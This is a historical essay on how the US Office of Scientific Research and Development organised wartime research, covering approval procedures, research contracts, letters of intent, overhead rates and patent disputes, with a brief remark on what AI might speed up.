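# The Office of Scientific Research and Development: how its organisation sped up wartime science, and what that implies for AI

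## What was the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and what did it replace?

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the civilian agency through which the United States government directed research on weapons and military medicine in the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in June 1941 and chose Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and science administrator, to run it. OSRD absorbed the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which Bush had started a year earlier. The NDRC became its weapons arm, alongside a new Committee on Medical Research (CMR). Bush's staff paid universities and companies to do the research rather than doing it themselves. By the middle of 1946 they had spent over $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022).

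People remember the office mainly for its speed. James Phinney Baxter, its official historian, called the first chapter of *Scientists Against Time* (1946) "Organization Saves Time". He writes that before the war, people concerned with military science generally assumed a new weapon would take at least four years to get from the first idea to quantity production. Bush's office had about five years for dozens of lines of work at once. It is harder than the chapter title suggests to tell whether organisation saved the time or money and manpower did. Bush wrote the foreword to Baxter's book, and Gross and Sampat warn that the participants who left first-hand accounts had a policy interest in how the country remembered the office.

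### American military research in 1939

When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, the American Army and Navy did most of their research in their own laboratories, such as the one the Navy had opened at Anacostia, in Washington, in 1923. Few outstanding scientists worked in them, because industry and the universities offered better pay and more freedom, and everyone expected a war to fill the laboratories' time with routine testing. The laboratories also answered to the officers who bought weapons. Bush told a House committee in 1945 that buying weapons and doing research were incompatible, because a buyer wants a standard design and a steady supply, and research disrupts both. Baxter adds that a buying office with its own research staff "tends to think all its geese are swans" and is slow to take up outsiders' suggestions.

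The laboratories were short of money as well, partly by the Army's own choice. In 1936 the General Staff halved its research and development allocations because it thought its range of weapons adequate and wanted the money for repair, replacement and production, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*. When Bush asked around a few years later, he found that officers knew little about what science could offer them in a war, and that scientists did not know what the officers needed.

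Civilian science had an official route to the government. Congress had chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to give unpaid advice to any department that asked, and the Academy had set up a National Research Council in 1916 to organise research in peace and war. The Council had no funds of its own. Under a ruling by the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, the Academy had to put up the working money when it administered research for a federal agency. The Academy also had to wait to be asked, and Frank Jewett, its president and the head of Bell Telephone Laboratories, compared it to "a doctor waiting for clients".

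This route was sometimes useful. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army's air forces, testified after the war that he had taken problems to the Academy for years and that it had been "a tower of strength". But Arnold knew what to ask for, and the Academy and the Council did little defence work. In the year before the NDRC began, their defence contracts totalled about $245,000.

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which Congress had created in 1915 to direct the scientific study of flight, worked better. It had its own appropriations, wind tunnels and staff, and could place contracts with universities. The heads of Army and Navy aviation sat on the committee beside the civilians, so the people who needed the results helped to choose the problems. But NACA dealt only with aircraft, not with other military problems such as submarines or artillery.

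### One page and ten minutes

Bush joined NACA in 1938 and became its chairman the next year, soon after moving from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to Washington as president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation. He wanted a similar committee for everything except flight. He discussed the idea with Jewett, MIT president Karl Compton and Harvard president James Conant, and in May 1940 he had NACA's secretary draft an act of Congress.

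Germany advanced through France before anything came of the draft. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, got Bush a meeting with the President on 12 June 1940. Bush brought a single page, which held four short paragraphs according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Research Committee*, and six bullet points according to Carnegie Science, the current name of Bush's old institution. Both report that Roosevelt approved it after ten minutes, though the scientists had been discussing the idea for months. Roosevelt probably saved more time by suggesting that he could set up the committee by executive action, so that Bush would not have to wait for Congress.

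Roosevelt signed the letters of appointment on 15 June. Bush recruited his colleagues by telephone, and Conant asked only whether the plan was real and whether Bush would head it. By 20 June the Army had handed over three lists of research projects. The committee was legally created a week later, on 27 June, by order of the Council of National Defense, a group of six cabinet secretaries that dated from the First World War and that Roosevelt had revived the month before. Through the Council, Bush could draw on money already at the President's disposal. He asked for $10 million in early July and got $6.5 million. On 29 August, eleven weeks after the meeting at the White House, the committee approved its first batch of chemistry contracts, with nineteen institutions.

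Some people in Washington complained that a small group of scientists had bypassed the established channels to seize money and authority. Bush agreed. "That, in fact, is exactly what it was," he wrote in his memoirs, adding that the established channels would have meant delay and perhaps the loss of the committee's independence. His claim about delay and independence needs testing, since he was not a neutral witness.

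### What the committee could not do, and what the 1941 order added

By its first anniversary the NDRC had placed more than 200 contracts, and three gaps in its work were clear. It did not handle development, the engineering that turns a working laboratory device into something a factory can make. At their first meeting the members had resolved to stick to research and leave development to the Army and Navy, where it lagged badly. The NDRC also did not cover medicine, although disease had killed more servicemen than battle wounds had in nearly every earlier American war. Finally, it had no regular way to coordinate its programme with those of the Army, the Navy and NACA, so each could be working without knowing what the others were doing.

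*Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941), dated 28 June, dealt with all three. The new office could support work aimed at "creating, developing, and improving" weapons, so Bush's contractors could develop a device to just short of production. The order set up the CMR, with members from the Army, the Navy and the civilian health service alongside the scientists. It also created an Advisory Council, where the chairman of NACA and officers of both services sat with Bush, and allowed the office to review the services' own research programmes. Bush could advise the Army and Navy about their research, but the order gave him no power to stop or redirect it.

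Bush now answered directly to Roosevelt, and Congress voted the office its own appropriations, so he no longer depended on the President's discretionary funds. The NDRC, chaired by Conant, became an advisory body that recommended contracts to him. Bush had not wanted to take on medical research, and later observed that "medical men tend to have more feuds than the rest of the population". He agreed only after being assured that Roosevelt would back him against rival agencies.

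The United States entered the war in December 1941, when the office was less than six months old. In August 1942, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9219* (1942) extended to the office the wartime contracting powers he had created just after Pearl Harbor. That December the NDRC, which had begun with five divisions, regrouped its work into eighteen, plus some panels and special sections. The Army took over the atomic programme in mid-1943. The most intense research lasted until mid-1945, after which most of the staff left. Harry Truman's order abolishing the office took effect at the end of December 1947 (Truman Library, *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development*).

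### What the office was hurrying

The two largest programmes were radar and rockets. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT built radar sets that located aircraft and ships with very short radio waves. Its work started from the magnetron, a powerful transmitting tube that a British mission had brought to Washington in September 1940. The California Institute of Technology did most of the rocket work.

The proximity fuze was a radio set small enough to fit inside an artillery shell and tough enough to survive being fired, and it detonated the shell near its target. The antisubmarine programme, which began after an Academy panel told the Navy that its detection gear was unreliable, produced better ways to find and sink U-boats. The atomic section investigated whether a uranium bomb was possible, and its work became the Manhattan Project. On the medical side, the CMR helped move penicillin from the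 laboratory into mass production, and its malaria programme supported the development of the drug chloroquine. There were also dozens of smaller efforts, including work on explosives, gun aiming, vaccines and oxygen masks.

### Friction and resources

Friction or a shortage of resources can slow a research programme. Friction is delay caused by approvals, negotiation, rivalry or missing information rather than by the research itself. Resources are the money, people, equipment and materials used in the work, and a programme with too few of them is slow even without friction.

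An example of administrative friction appears in the Academy's files. In February 1940 the Army Corps of Engineers, worried about air raids on American cities, asked the Academy for the data it would need to design bomb shelters. The two sides discussed the scope of the study, and the Academy appointed a committee in June, four months after the request. None of that delay was caused by experiments. The Radiation Laboratory is an example of the effect of resources. At its peak it employed over 4,000 people, enough to build and test many designs at the same time, however long the paperwork took.

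A delay in approving funds can look like a shortage of money. In July 1941 Congress was late in passing the annual appropriations, and the Radiation Laboratory seemed about to run out of money for salaries. MIT's trustees promised half a million dollars to pay the key staff, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally promised the same amount. Congress provided the money soon afterwards.

The distinction also affects what we can expect from AI. Software that does calculations or plans experiments adds to a programme's resources, but it would have done little to help the Corps of Engineers between February and June 1940 unless it had also shortened the argument over scope.

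A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether the same money, spent through the old channels, would have produced results as soon, because funding and organisation changed together in June 1940. The NDRC's first allocation was more than 25 times what the Academy and the Research Council had held in defence contracts the year before. The mood in Washington also changed. Most of the four months spent on the bomb-shelter request fell before the collapse of France, when few people there were in a hurry, so comparing them with the NDRC's eleven weeks unfairly favours the NDRC.

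Japan offers a rough comparison. Its three civilian science agencies had a combined budget of about 44 million yen a year, which Baxter estimates was worth roughly $44 million because Japanese scientists earned so little. The OSRD spent $39.6 million in its first year. Yet by 1945 Japanese radar research was three or four years behind. The Japanese Army and Navy distrusted civilian scientists and told them little. They also distrusted each other, and built radar identification systems on different frequencies, so neither could tell the other's aircraft from an American one. Baxter puts most of the blame on this friction, but he also says Japan's industrial laboratories were far inferior to America's, so similar budgets did not mean similar resources.

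Britain's record complicates Bush's side of the argument. In a 1968 foreword, Bush described British war research as split among many groups and largely dependent on money from military channels, which is close to the arrangement he had refused for himself. Yet that system had produced the magnetron and the radar warning network that got British fighters into the air in time in 1940. Baxter argues that it worked because British scientists and officers had lived with the German threat for years and had learned each other's problems early. If he is right, existing channels can work quickly when the people in them already share information and a sense of urgency, and American officers and scientists had little of either in 1939.

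## Who could approve a project, and how quickly?

In October 1940 a group of chemists working for the NDRC met in Washington and heard that the Navy needed a portable meter to measure the oxygen in the gas its aviators breathed. Linus Pauling, who had come from the California Institute of Technology, thought about the problem for several days. He realised that magnets attract oxygen much more strongly than they attract other common gases, and designed a meter that used the difference. His institute soon developed it under an NDRC contract, according to Baxter.

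Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began "at grass roots", where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. But the specialists couldn't commit government money on their own authority. Their proposals needed approval from the committee and then from Bush.

### From a section to Bush

The specialists worked in sections, small groups that each handled one type of military problem within a larger NDRC division. A section could take up an idea from its own members, the Army or Navy, or an Allied government. It then wrote a proposal with a plan of action, possible contractors, a cost and a likely duration. The committee voted on proposals at a weekly meeting and sent them to Bush, who made the final decision. Urgent requests could go straight to Bush, who could authorise them immediately. Gross and Sampat describe this procedure, drawing on the administrative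 history that Irvin Stewart, the office's executive secretary, published in 1948.

The committee had one member from the Army and one from the Navy, so the services could object in the same meeting as the scientists. Members wanted assurance that "the work would be well done", which either a strong proposal or the contractor's reputation could give them. Relying on reputation was quicker than examining every technical plan from scratch, but it favoured people the members already knew.

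Sections could also start from a list of contractors. In the summer of 1940 Frank Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities to ask about their staff and facilities, and James Conant asked fifty of the best-equipped for more detail. By early August Carroll Wilson, Bush's assistant, had compiled the replies into a report that the staff called "the Bible".

Bush reduced the number of decisions by turning work away. He interpreted the committee's remit narrowly and excluded research on general steelmaking, synthetic rubber and substitutes for tung oil. The original plan had also given the NDRC the job of judging inventors' ideas. Bush supported a separate National Inventors' Council, which the Secretary of Commerce set up in July 1940. Its staff forwarded only the promising ideas.

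By March 1944, every project for a new weapon had to promise equipment in the field by the summer of 1945, according to The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*. This would have excluded most projects that needed four years, which is how long people before the war had expected a project to take.

### How long approval took

Gross and Sampat write that the office could review a project within a week. Baxter says that Bush or Stewart could always settle a contract quickly, whereas getting every official in a big department to agree could take a fortnight. The fortnight is his estimate of what would have happened elsewhere. The week is not an average, and no one seems to have published the average time between a section's draft and Bush's approval.

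The committee seems to have met only about once a month until September 1942, and then every week or two until Germany's defeat. In the first two years, a proposal that just missed a meeting could wait several weeks unless someone took it directly to Bush. Going directly to Bush may therefore have saved more time early on than the committee's routine did.

The committee approved the first chemistry contracts a little over eight weeks after its first regular meeting on 2 July 1940. This is only a rough check on how quickly it could approve projects, because the eight weeks covered much more than approval. The chemists also had to find out what the Army and Navy needed and which universities could do it. The universities agreed to begin before anyone had drawn up the contracts, and work was well under way when the September term started.

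The number of decisions was manageable. The NDRC placed about 1,500 contracts over five years, or about six a week, not counting extensions. A committee of eight can vote on six proposals in a meeting if it trusts the sections that wrote them.

If Baxter is right about the fortnight, quick approval saved at most two weeks each time, or about one per cent of a four-year project. The saving would be larger for long projects, which needed renewing several times because NDRC contracts often ran for only about six months. But between renewals, researchers could change their methods without asking anyone, because the contract specified the problem and not how to solve it. Bush's office probably saved more time by requiring fewer approvals than by granting each one faster.

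Government investigators also had to clear each person before he or she could start work for the NDRC, and a quick vote did not shorten these security checks.

### Why medical proposals took a different route

The CMR mostly waited for laboratories to send it proposals, whereas NDRC sections wrote their own. The CMR passed the proposals to the Division of Medical Sciences at the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm. More than thirty of the division's committees, whose members included hundreds of leading medical researchers, reviewed the applications in consultation with Army and Navy medical officers. The division gave each application a letter grade and sent the reviews back to the CMR, which usually followed its advice. Bush gave the final approval. If no laboratory had proposed work on a problem that the CMR thought important, CMR members approached suitable researchers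 themselves.

Peer review of this kind, in which specialists judge other specialists' funding applications, is now routine in medical research but was new on this scale in 1941. Before the war, private foundations had funded most medical research, first through block grants to institutions and later through grants to particular scientists.

A section of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) did not need outside reviewers because its members had chosen the problem and looked for the contractor themselves. The Committee on Medical Research (CMR) had to compare proposals from laboratories it had not approached, so it needed reviewers who knew each specialty.

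The reviewers were also already in place, because the Research Council had organised its medical committees a year before the CMR existed, around the problems that the services expected to face. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Postwar Organization of Science* calls the medical division the foundation on which the CMR built its programme. Hiring the division under contract spared the CMR from recruiting hundreds of reviewers, which probably saved months at the start, even if more people then had to handle each proposal.

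There are no figures for how long the grading took. Baxter says that Research Council committees were often "slow and cumbrous", but he is describing the Council's committees in general, which each covered a large field of science and had no money to spend. The medical committees had narrower subjects, and a good grade from them usually led to a contract.

The CMR placed about 570 contracts with roughly a tenth of the NDRC's budget, so its average contract was about a quarter the size of the NDRC's. The office therefore gave its smallest projects the most elaborate review. If the grading did add a few weeks, it delayed proposals from outside, where the office had the most to learn from a second opinion.

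### What Bush delegated and what he kept

In 1940 Bush gave each civilian member of the committee a class of problems to supervise and kept none for himself. Richard Tolman, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology, took armour and ordnance. Conant took bombs, fuels, gases and other chemical problems, Jewett took communications and transport, and Karl Compton took detection, controls and instruments. Conway Coe, the Commissioner of Patents, handled patents and inventions. Each division head set up sections, which the planners expected to be "the real working groups".

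The divisions chose problems, found contractors and followed the work. Bush made the final decision on each contract and could reject the NDRC's advice or act without it. He also controlled how the office was organised. In late 1941 he decided that the country should make an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb and that the NDRC's uranium section was not properly organised for it. He consulted scientists and administrators first, and on 28 November he explained to the NDRC why he wanted the programme moved outside it, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

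By late 1942 the original divisions no longer suited the work, and that December the NDRC replaced them with the eighteen narrower ones. Alfred Loomis, for example, became chief of Division 14, which handled only radar, and Harold Hazen became chief of Division 7, which handled fire control, the aiming of guns. Each of the old divisions had been run by a member of the committee that judged its proposals. The new chiefs were not members, so the committee had less of a stake in any of the requests it compared.

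At its peak the office had about 1,500 people, 850 of them full-time paid staff and the rest part-time or unpaid. They oversaw tens of thousands of scientists and engineers. About a third of the full-time staff worked for Stewart, who ran contracts and finance centrally while the divisions dealt with the science. Bush credited the office's success to "extreme decentralization", but only the scientific side was decentralised. Larry Owens, in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (1994), stresses that Bush centralised the management of research in Washington and left the research itself to private contractors.

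The small staff looks less remarkable once the contractors' own managers are counted. A university typically provided a project's space and management, along with some of the scientists. The Radiation Laboratory had its own director, associate director and steering committee to run a staff of over 4,000, so Bush's office could approve a programme of that size without hiring people to manage it day to day. The office would have needed many more staff to oversee thousands of scattered researchers, each on a separate contract.

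### Jewett's complaint

Jewett thought Bush had delegated too much. In a letter dated 29 October 1942, he complained that division heads had wide authority but too little support from experienced executives, and he called the arrangement "amateurish". Bush replied the next day that Conant and his colleagues were doing excellent work, and that the office had to be decentralised because its value depended on the judgement of the scientists closest to the problems (both letters cited in Owens).

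Jewett was an insider who had helped to found the NDRC and had run one of its first divisions. He had also led Bell Telephone Laboratories since 1925, so he knew what a professionally managed research organisation looked like. He was right about the lack of experience. Gross and Sampat note that many of the office's scientific leaders had never worked in applied research, let alone managed it.

Bush's reply is a good argument for letting scientists choose the research, but it doesn't address the complaint about support. A division chief could have kept full authority over the science and still had an experienced manager beside him. Stewart's staff provided some of that help by handling contracts and accounts for the scientists. The December reorganisation, less than ten weeks after the letters, gave each chief a narrower field, which may have made the job easier, but it increased the number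 of chiefs and did not return their authority to Bush.

### The dispute over radar and gun aiming

Delegation worked best when a problem fell within one division, but radar-guided gun aiming involved two. Fire-control equipment calculates where a gun must point to hit a moving target. Before radar, crews tracked aircraft through optical sights and fed the readings into a mechanical calculator. Radar could supply the target's position at night or through cloud, but the radar and the calculator had to be designed to work together. Hazen's Division 7 and Loomis's Division 14 both had a claim to the work.

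Gross and Sampat, citing the historian David Mindell, report that the two divisions sometimes argued over such projects. A joint venture between divisions resolved at least one dispute, and Bush resolved another by decree. It is unknown how many weeks the arguments delayed the work.

In the first structure, Compton supervised both detection and controls, so he could have settled a quarrel between the radar and gun-aiming sections himself. After December 1942 the two subjects had separate chiefs of equal rank, and any dispute they couldn't settle went to the committee or to Bush. Security rules may have made disputes harder to resolve, since a division could share only the information that the receiving division needed for its work, although related divisions could have members in common.

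The office had created this friction itself. Bush could end it by decree because he had kept the final decision, but doing so took up his time, and the rest of the system depended on his quick answers.

### Direct access to Roosevelt

Because Bush answered only to Roosevelt, no cabinet secretary had to sign off on his contracts. In a 1970 letter quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' history of itself, Bush gave two reasons for setting up the agency outside the Academy. It needed large sums of money, and it needed the President's delegated authority in order to deal with the Army and Navy as an independent body.

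Gross and Sampat say Bush used his access to Roosevelt "sparingly", though there is no count of how often. He also had other ways to get past opposition. When the Naval Research Laboratory treated the NDRC as a competitor, he lobbied other Navy offices for support and eventually prevailed. His access probably helped him even when he didn't use it, because officials knew he could go to the President if they obstructed him.

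Access to the White House did not always bring quick results. A few days after Pearl Harbor, Conant went to Harry Hopkins and proposed an Army and Navy committee on new weapons, chaired by Bush, that would report directly to the President. In March 1942 Bush suggested to Roosevelt a high-level review of the office's weapons work. The resulting committee first met on 12 May, five months after Conant's visit, and reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Bush could approve a research contract in a day, but he could not get the services to include civilians in their planning as quickly.

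### Proceeding without the services' approval

The office also had the authority and the money to start research that the Army and Navy had not approved. After the 1941 order, its contractors could build a working model of a device that officers had turned down, so the officers could see it work before deciding whether to reject it again.

Bush's favourite example of the value of independence was the proximity fuze. He wrote in 1968 that the idea had looked absurd and that the fuze "would not have arrived through conventional channels". Baxter's account makes the example less clear, because he names the fuze and microwave radar as examples of new fields in which the services were more likely to ask the office for help. Officers may have doubted that the fuze would work and still not have opposed research on it.

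No one seems to have counted how often the office went ahead over an objection. This was probably uncommon, because the Army, the Navy or both assigned at least one officer to each project. The services were less welcoming when civilians tried to improve weapons they already had, such as rifles, artillery and tanks. Baxter says the Army's Ordnance Department had little desire for the NDRC's help with tanks. In principle Bush could have paid for tank research anyway, but his scientists needed the services' permission to use military equipment and facilities, and only the Army could put a better tank into use.

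## How did its contracts let work start before the terms were settled?

Bush's approval committed the office's money, but the office had no laboratories of its own. At its first regular meeting, on 2 July 1940, the NDRC decided to pay other institutions to do the research. Gross and Sampat call this a radical move for its time. Outside agriculture, the federal government paid for very little research beyond its own laboratories. Earlier plans for more federal support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted to know what their money was buying.

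The NDRC had a few precedents. NACA could already hire universities, and the Navy and the National Bureau of Standards had paid Columbia University for early uranium experiments, according to Manhattan District (1946), the official history of how the atomic bomb project handled patents. But these arrangements were small, and the NDRC had no standard contract it could copy for hundreds of laboratories.

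New government laboratories would have been slow to set up. Bush would have needed buildings, equipment and managers, and he would have had to persuade scientists to take government jobs, which most of the best ones had avoided before the war. Universities and companies already had the people and the equipment. Under a contract, a chemist could start on a military problem in his usual laboratory, with his usual employer still paying him. Jewett's January 1942 article, *Science in the Defense Program*, describes a University of California project that cost about $1 million a year. The university's professors moved from teaching to war work on the same salaries. People it hired from other universities also kept their salaries, and got a payment towards the cost of moving.

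### Choosing the contractor

A section usually had a contractor in mind before the committee voted on its proposal. Stewart wrote that the need for speed "hung like a sword over the head of the Committee", and the rule was to prefer the institution that would need the fewest new staff and the least new equipment or space. Low cost and spreading the work around the country mattered less, which is partly why a few institutions received most of the money.

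This rule saved the months that a less prepared laboratory would have spent recruiting and ordering equipment. It also let many contractors start at short notice. A university that already had chemists and a working laboratory could begin as soon as someone in Washington told it to, without waiting for the money to arrive.

After Pearl Harbor, the office surveyed industrial laboratories and plants to add to the list of universities it had compiled in 1940. It mainly wanted companies for the later stages of development, between a laboratory trial and large-scale production. If the company that finished the design could also manufacture the device, nobody would have to teach a second company how it worked.

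The rule was less useful in a new field. MIT can't have had close to 4,000 radar specialists in 1940, so most of the Radiation Laboratory's eventual staff must have been new to MIT, new to radar or both. A good host helped the laboratory start quickly, but it still had to recruit.

### Why the government could not buy research like boots

A government buying boots can write a specification, invite bids and accept the lowest one from a company that can meet it. It can also demand a performance bond, money that the supplier forfeits if it fails to deliver. Bush argued that none of this was possible for research. In a December 1945 letter to Senator Harley Kilgore, quoted in Larry Owens's *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, he pointed out that neither side knows at the start what the researchers will find, how they will find it or what it will cost.

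Competitive bidding would be especially misleading for research, because two laboratories bidding on the same problem may have completely different ideas of what solving it involves, unlike two companies bidding to supply the same boots. The lowest bid could easily come from the laboratory that understood the problem least. Preparing and comparing the bids would also take time.

Bush was defending his office's record to Kilgore, who had argued during the war that the public should own inventions it had paid for. Bush's argument is still convincing for early research, but it is weaker for late development, when engineers know roughly what they will build and a buyer could reasonably specify some of it.

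### The contract, clause by clause

In the research contract, the office described a problem and asked the contractor to conduct "studies and experimental investigations" on it. Stewart explained that the office kept this clause flexible on purpose and did not try to dictate the method.

The contractor's main obligation was to send the committee a final report of its findings and conclusions. A report that an idea would not work fulfilled the contract as well as a report of success. This made it easier for a good laboratory to accept a risky problem, because it would not lose its payment or forfeit a bond if the project failed. Failed projects were also useful to the office, since other contractors could avoid repeating the work.

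The report's due date gave the committee a set time to judge the project, even though nobody could promise a discovery by then.

The government repaid contractors' costs but paid no profit. Contractors claimed salaries, equipment and supplies by voucher, and received a separate allowance for overhead. Jewett calls this principle "no-profit no-loss" and says it applied to universities, companies and the people they employed. It covered both contracts worth a few hundred dollars in total and contracts that cost $200,000 to $300,000 a month.

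Contracts were short, often about six months, with an informal understanding that the office would extend them if the work was going well. This let Bush commit a small amount of money quickly and drop a disappointing project by letting its contract run out. The contractor took more of a risk, because a university that had moved its chemists out of teaching had only an unwritten promise that the money would continue after six months. The arrangement therefore depended on universities trusting Bush's staff.

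Bush called this approach "giving a man his head", and insisted that the office could leave a researcher free while still agreeing with him on his objectives. The historian Daniel Fox describes the result as "part contract and part grant". That description fits the researcher's daily work, but the arrangement was clearly a contract in one important respect, because the government was buying work on a military problem it wanted solved.

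In practice, the distinction between research and a product could be unclear. When Linus Pauling asked the office in 1942 for a contract to develop a new version of his oxygen meter, he promised to supply one finished instrument. He also asked for the money as a single sum, not divided into salaries, wages and supplies, so he could spend it as the work required.

### Why the Public Health Service preferred grants

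The Public Health Service, the civilian health agency that competed with Bush for control of medical research, wanted to give scientists grants instead of contracts. A grant supports a researcher's own project and usually leaves the researcher free to change direction. Owens quotes a 1947 report to the President, which said scientists liked grants because they could follow promising leads, dealt with fewer officials and inspectors, and had no fixed schedule.

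Bush's contracts already offered part of the freedom of a grant, because they did not prescribe methods or require success. They differed in committing the laboratory to an agreed problem and date. These differences mattered less in medicine, where laboratories usually proposed the projects. A physiologist with a CMR contract may have noticed little difference from a grant unless he wanted to drop the military problem for one that interested him more.

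Grants could be simpler to administer. After the war the National Institutes of Health, the research arm of the Public Health Service, took over the CMR's medical contracts and moved largely to grants. At first it added a flat 8 per cent for overhead, so nobody had to calculate or audit a university's real costs. But universities complained that 8 per cent did not cover their overhead, according to *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025), and the ceiling rose to 15 per cent in 1958. A university might have tolerated such a loss on one small project in 1941, but a company seems less likely to have lent its best engineers on those terms.

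Baxter thinks Japan's wartime use of grants was a mistake. The Japanese Army and Navy gave small sums to individual scientists, whereas contracts with whole universities would have let large teams work on a problem together. This is only weak evidence against grants in general, because the services also told these scientists very little, so they would probably have struggled under contracts too.

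### Stewart's office and the Treasury's lawyer

The scientists on the committee did not know how to write a government contract, so in August 1940 Stewart asked Arthur Flemming, a member of the Civil Service Commission, for advice. Flemming sent him to Oscar Cox, the assistant general counsel of the Treasury, whose department was already advising other defence agencies. Stewart recorded a conversation with Cox on 21 August, eight days before the committee approved its first chemistry contracts.

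Owens considers Cox's expertise essential to the office's success as a contractor. It gave Bush the help of what was then the largest law department in Washington, without his having to spend months recruiting one. Stewart's record of the August conversation is in his office's accounting file, and he wrote to Cox about patent terms the following February, so Cox's advice evidently covered more than the first few contracts.

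The NDRC's place under the Council of National Defense also gave it the legal power to make contracts from the beginning, which Owens describes as a quick and convenient arrangement.

Stewart's central office then turned the committee's decisions into contracts and kept the list of available laboratories up to date. Because the contracts used standard clauses, the office had to win most arguments only once and could then reuse the wording with the next contractor.

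The drawback was that every contract passed through the same small staff. By January 1942 the NDRC had approved about 550 projects at more than 100 institutions and, according to Jewett, had placed contracts for most of them. Centralising the paperwork could have slowed everything down if research had had to wait for Stewart's office to finish it.

### Starting on a letter

Once Bush had approved a project, his office could send the contractor a letter of intent, a short letter that authorised the work and promised a formal contract later. Stewart wrote that contractors "almost invariably" began under these letters, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

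Work could get well ahead of its contract, as it did on Pauling's new oxygen meter. He had designed the original meter in 1940 and then proposed a version to fit the Navy's rebreather, a breathing apparatus that recycles exhaled air. Discussion began with a letter dated 18 June 1941, and on 25 July Bush authorised him to proceed, on the understanding that a $4,250 contract would follow as soon as possible. On 17 February 1942 Pauling wrote to Stewart that the work was three-quarters finished but the contract had still not come (Pauling, 1942).

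Permission came a little over five weeks after the first letter, but the formal contract was nearly seven months late, long enough for a typical six-month contract to have expired. If Pauling had waited for a signature, he would still not have started by February, when the United States had been at war for ten weeks.

The letter probably saved less than the full seven months. Stewart's staff had less reason to hurry over the contract when they knew that work was already under way, and they might have finished it much sooner if Pauling had been waiting. They may also have overlooked it. Pauling was writing because something had gone wrong, so his contract probably took longer than average. But even if the letter saved only two months, that is about four times the fortnight that Baxter's figures suggest Bush's quick approvals could save.

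The Radiation Laboratory is a much larger example, though its dates are harder to establish. It is usually said to have started work at MIT on 10 November 1940, months before MIT had a signed contract. The correspondence that Owens cites in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* fits this account but doesn't show when the two sides signed. MIT's administrators were exchanging letters about contracts in late October, Karl Compton wrote to Stewart on 1 November, and Stewart replied on 7 November.

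The delay would have mattered more at MIT than in Pauling's laboratory. The British mission brought the magnetron to Washington in September, and the new laboratory began work about two months later. Waiting another two months for a signature would have doubled that gap while German bombers were attacking British cities at night and British fighters needed better airborne radar to find them.

A letter of intent let a contractor start research while it and the office were still negotiating the terms. A slow negotiation therefore delayed the research only if it lasted longer than the contractor was willing to work without a contract. Universities mostly trusted Bush and his colleagues and had some money of their own, so the office could use letters widely with them.

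Caltech presumably paid Pauling's costs itself until it had a contract to claim them under. That was easy for $4,250, but a laboratory spending hundreds of thousands of dollars a month could not have run that way for long, as MIT discovered when Congress was late with the money in July 1941.

A missing contract could also cause practical trouble. Pauling had bought supplies with a government priority certificate issued for his project, and he asked Stewart to keep the project number on the new contract so that he could go on using those supplies.

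### Paying for overhead

A university that lends a laboratory to the government still has to heat it, clean it and pay the clerks who order its supplies. It is hard to say how much of these indirect costs belongs to any one project, and before the war, researchers outside the government had little experience of charging Washington for them. Having every contractor work out its real overhead and then negotiating a rate with each one might have taken the office months, and there were no agreed accounting standards for doing it.

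Bush's staff instead used two flat percentages, 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for companies. Companies received more because they had to raise capital commercially and pay taxes from which universities were exempt. Jewett calls the rules "more or less arbitrary but seemingly equitable", though he had a stake in them, since his own Bell Telephone Laboratories held NDRC contracts.

Both percentages applied to salaries, as Jewett's article reported while the system was operating. The 2025 paper also gives the university rate as 50 per cent of salaries, but NBER's *Indirect Cost Recovery in Research Funding*, a short summary of that paper, gives it as 50 per cent of direct costs, which would include equipment and supplies.

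Suppose that a project needed $12,000 for salaries and $8,000 for equipment and supplies. The two readings would give these payments:

| | University | Company |
|---|---:|---:|
| Salaries | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Equipment and supplies | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Overhead, as a percentage of salaries | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Total payment | $26,000 | $32,000 |
| Total if overhead had applied to all direct costs | $30,000 | $40,000 |

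In this example, overhead is 30 per cent of direct costs for the university and 60 per cent for the company, so the rates were less generous than they sound. A project that spent heavily on equipment and little on salaries would have received an even smaller percentage.

Azoulay and colleagues date the policy to 1942, but Jewett described it as normal practice that January, so it probably began before that year. The rates became less uniform over time. A small staff audited the largest contractors and told them which costs counted as overhead. MIT kept the 50 per cent rate for its smaller contracts but negotiated ceilings on what it could claim, and settled its total overhead only at the end of the war.

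The audits found that, under the flat rates, the office had overpaid 51 per cent of the large contractors, which had to refund the difference. That percentage does not show how much money was involved. The office had accepted a crude estimate in 1941 or 1942 so that laboratories could get on with their work, and it corrected the estimate when the work was done. People still argued about true costs, and James Killian of MIT complained that the correct rate was a "metaphysical concept", but most of the argument took place when a delay no longer held up a weapon.

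### The argument over patents

Patent terms were harder to postpone. The NDRC's first contracts gave the committee sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. The reasoning was that the public should own what it had paid for. Most universities could accept this, but several companies refused to sign.

Stewart later set out the companies' objections sympathetically. The NDRC was asking them to move their best people from their own work to government problems, at cost. Many of the problems were in fields where a company had spent years and a great deal of its own money building expertise. Its engineers might have made the same invention a few years later anyway, or the government might have contributed only a small change to something the company had already invented. Under the NDRC's clause, the company could lose the right to use the invention in its own business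 while the government licensed it to a competitor.

*The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) suggests that patriotism can make companies less concerned about ownership in a crisis. In 1940, when the United States was still at peace, patriotism was not enough to make these companies accept the risk.

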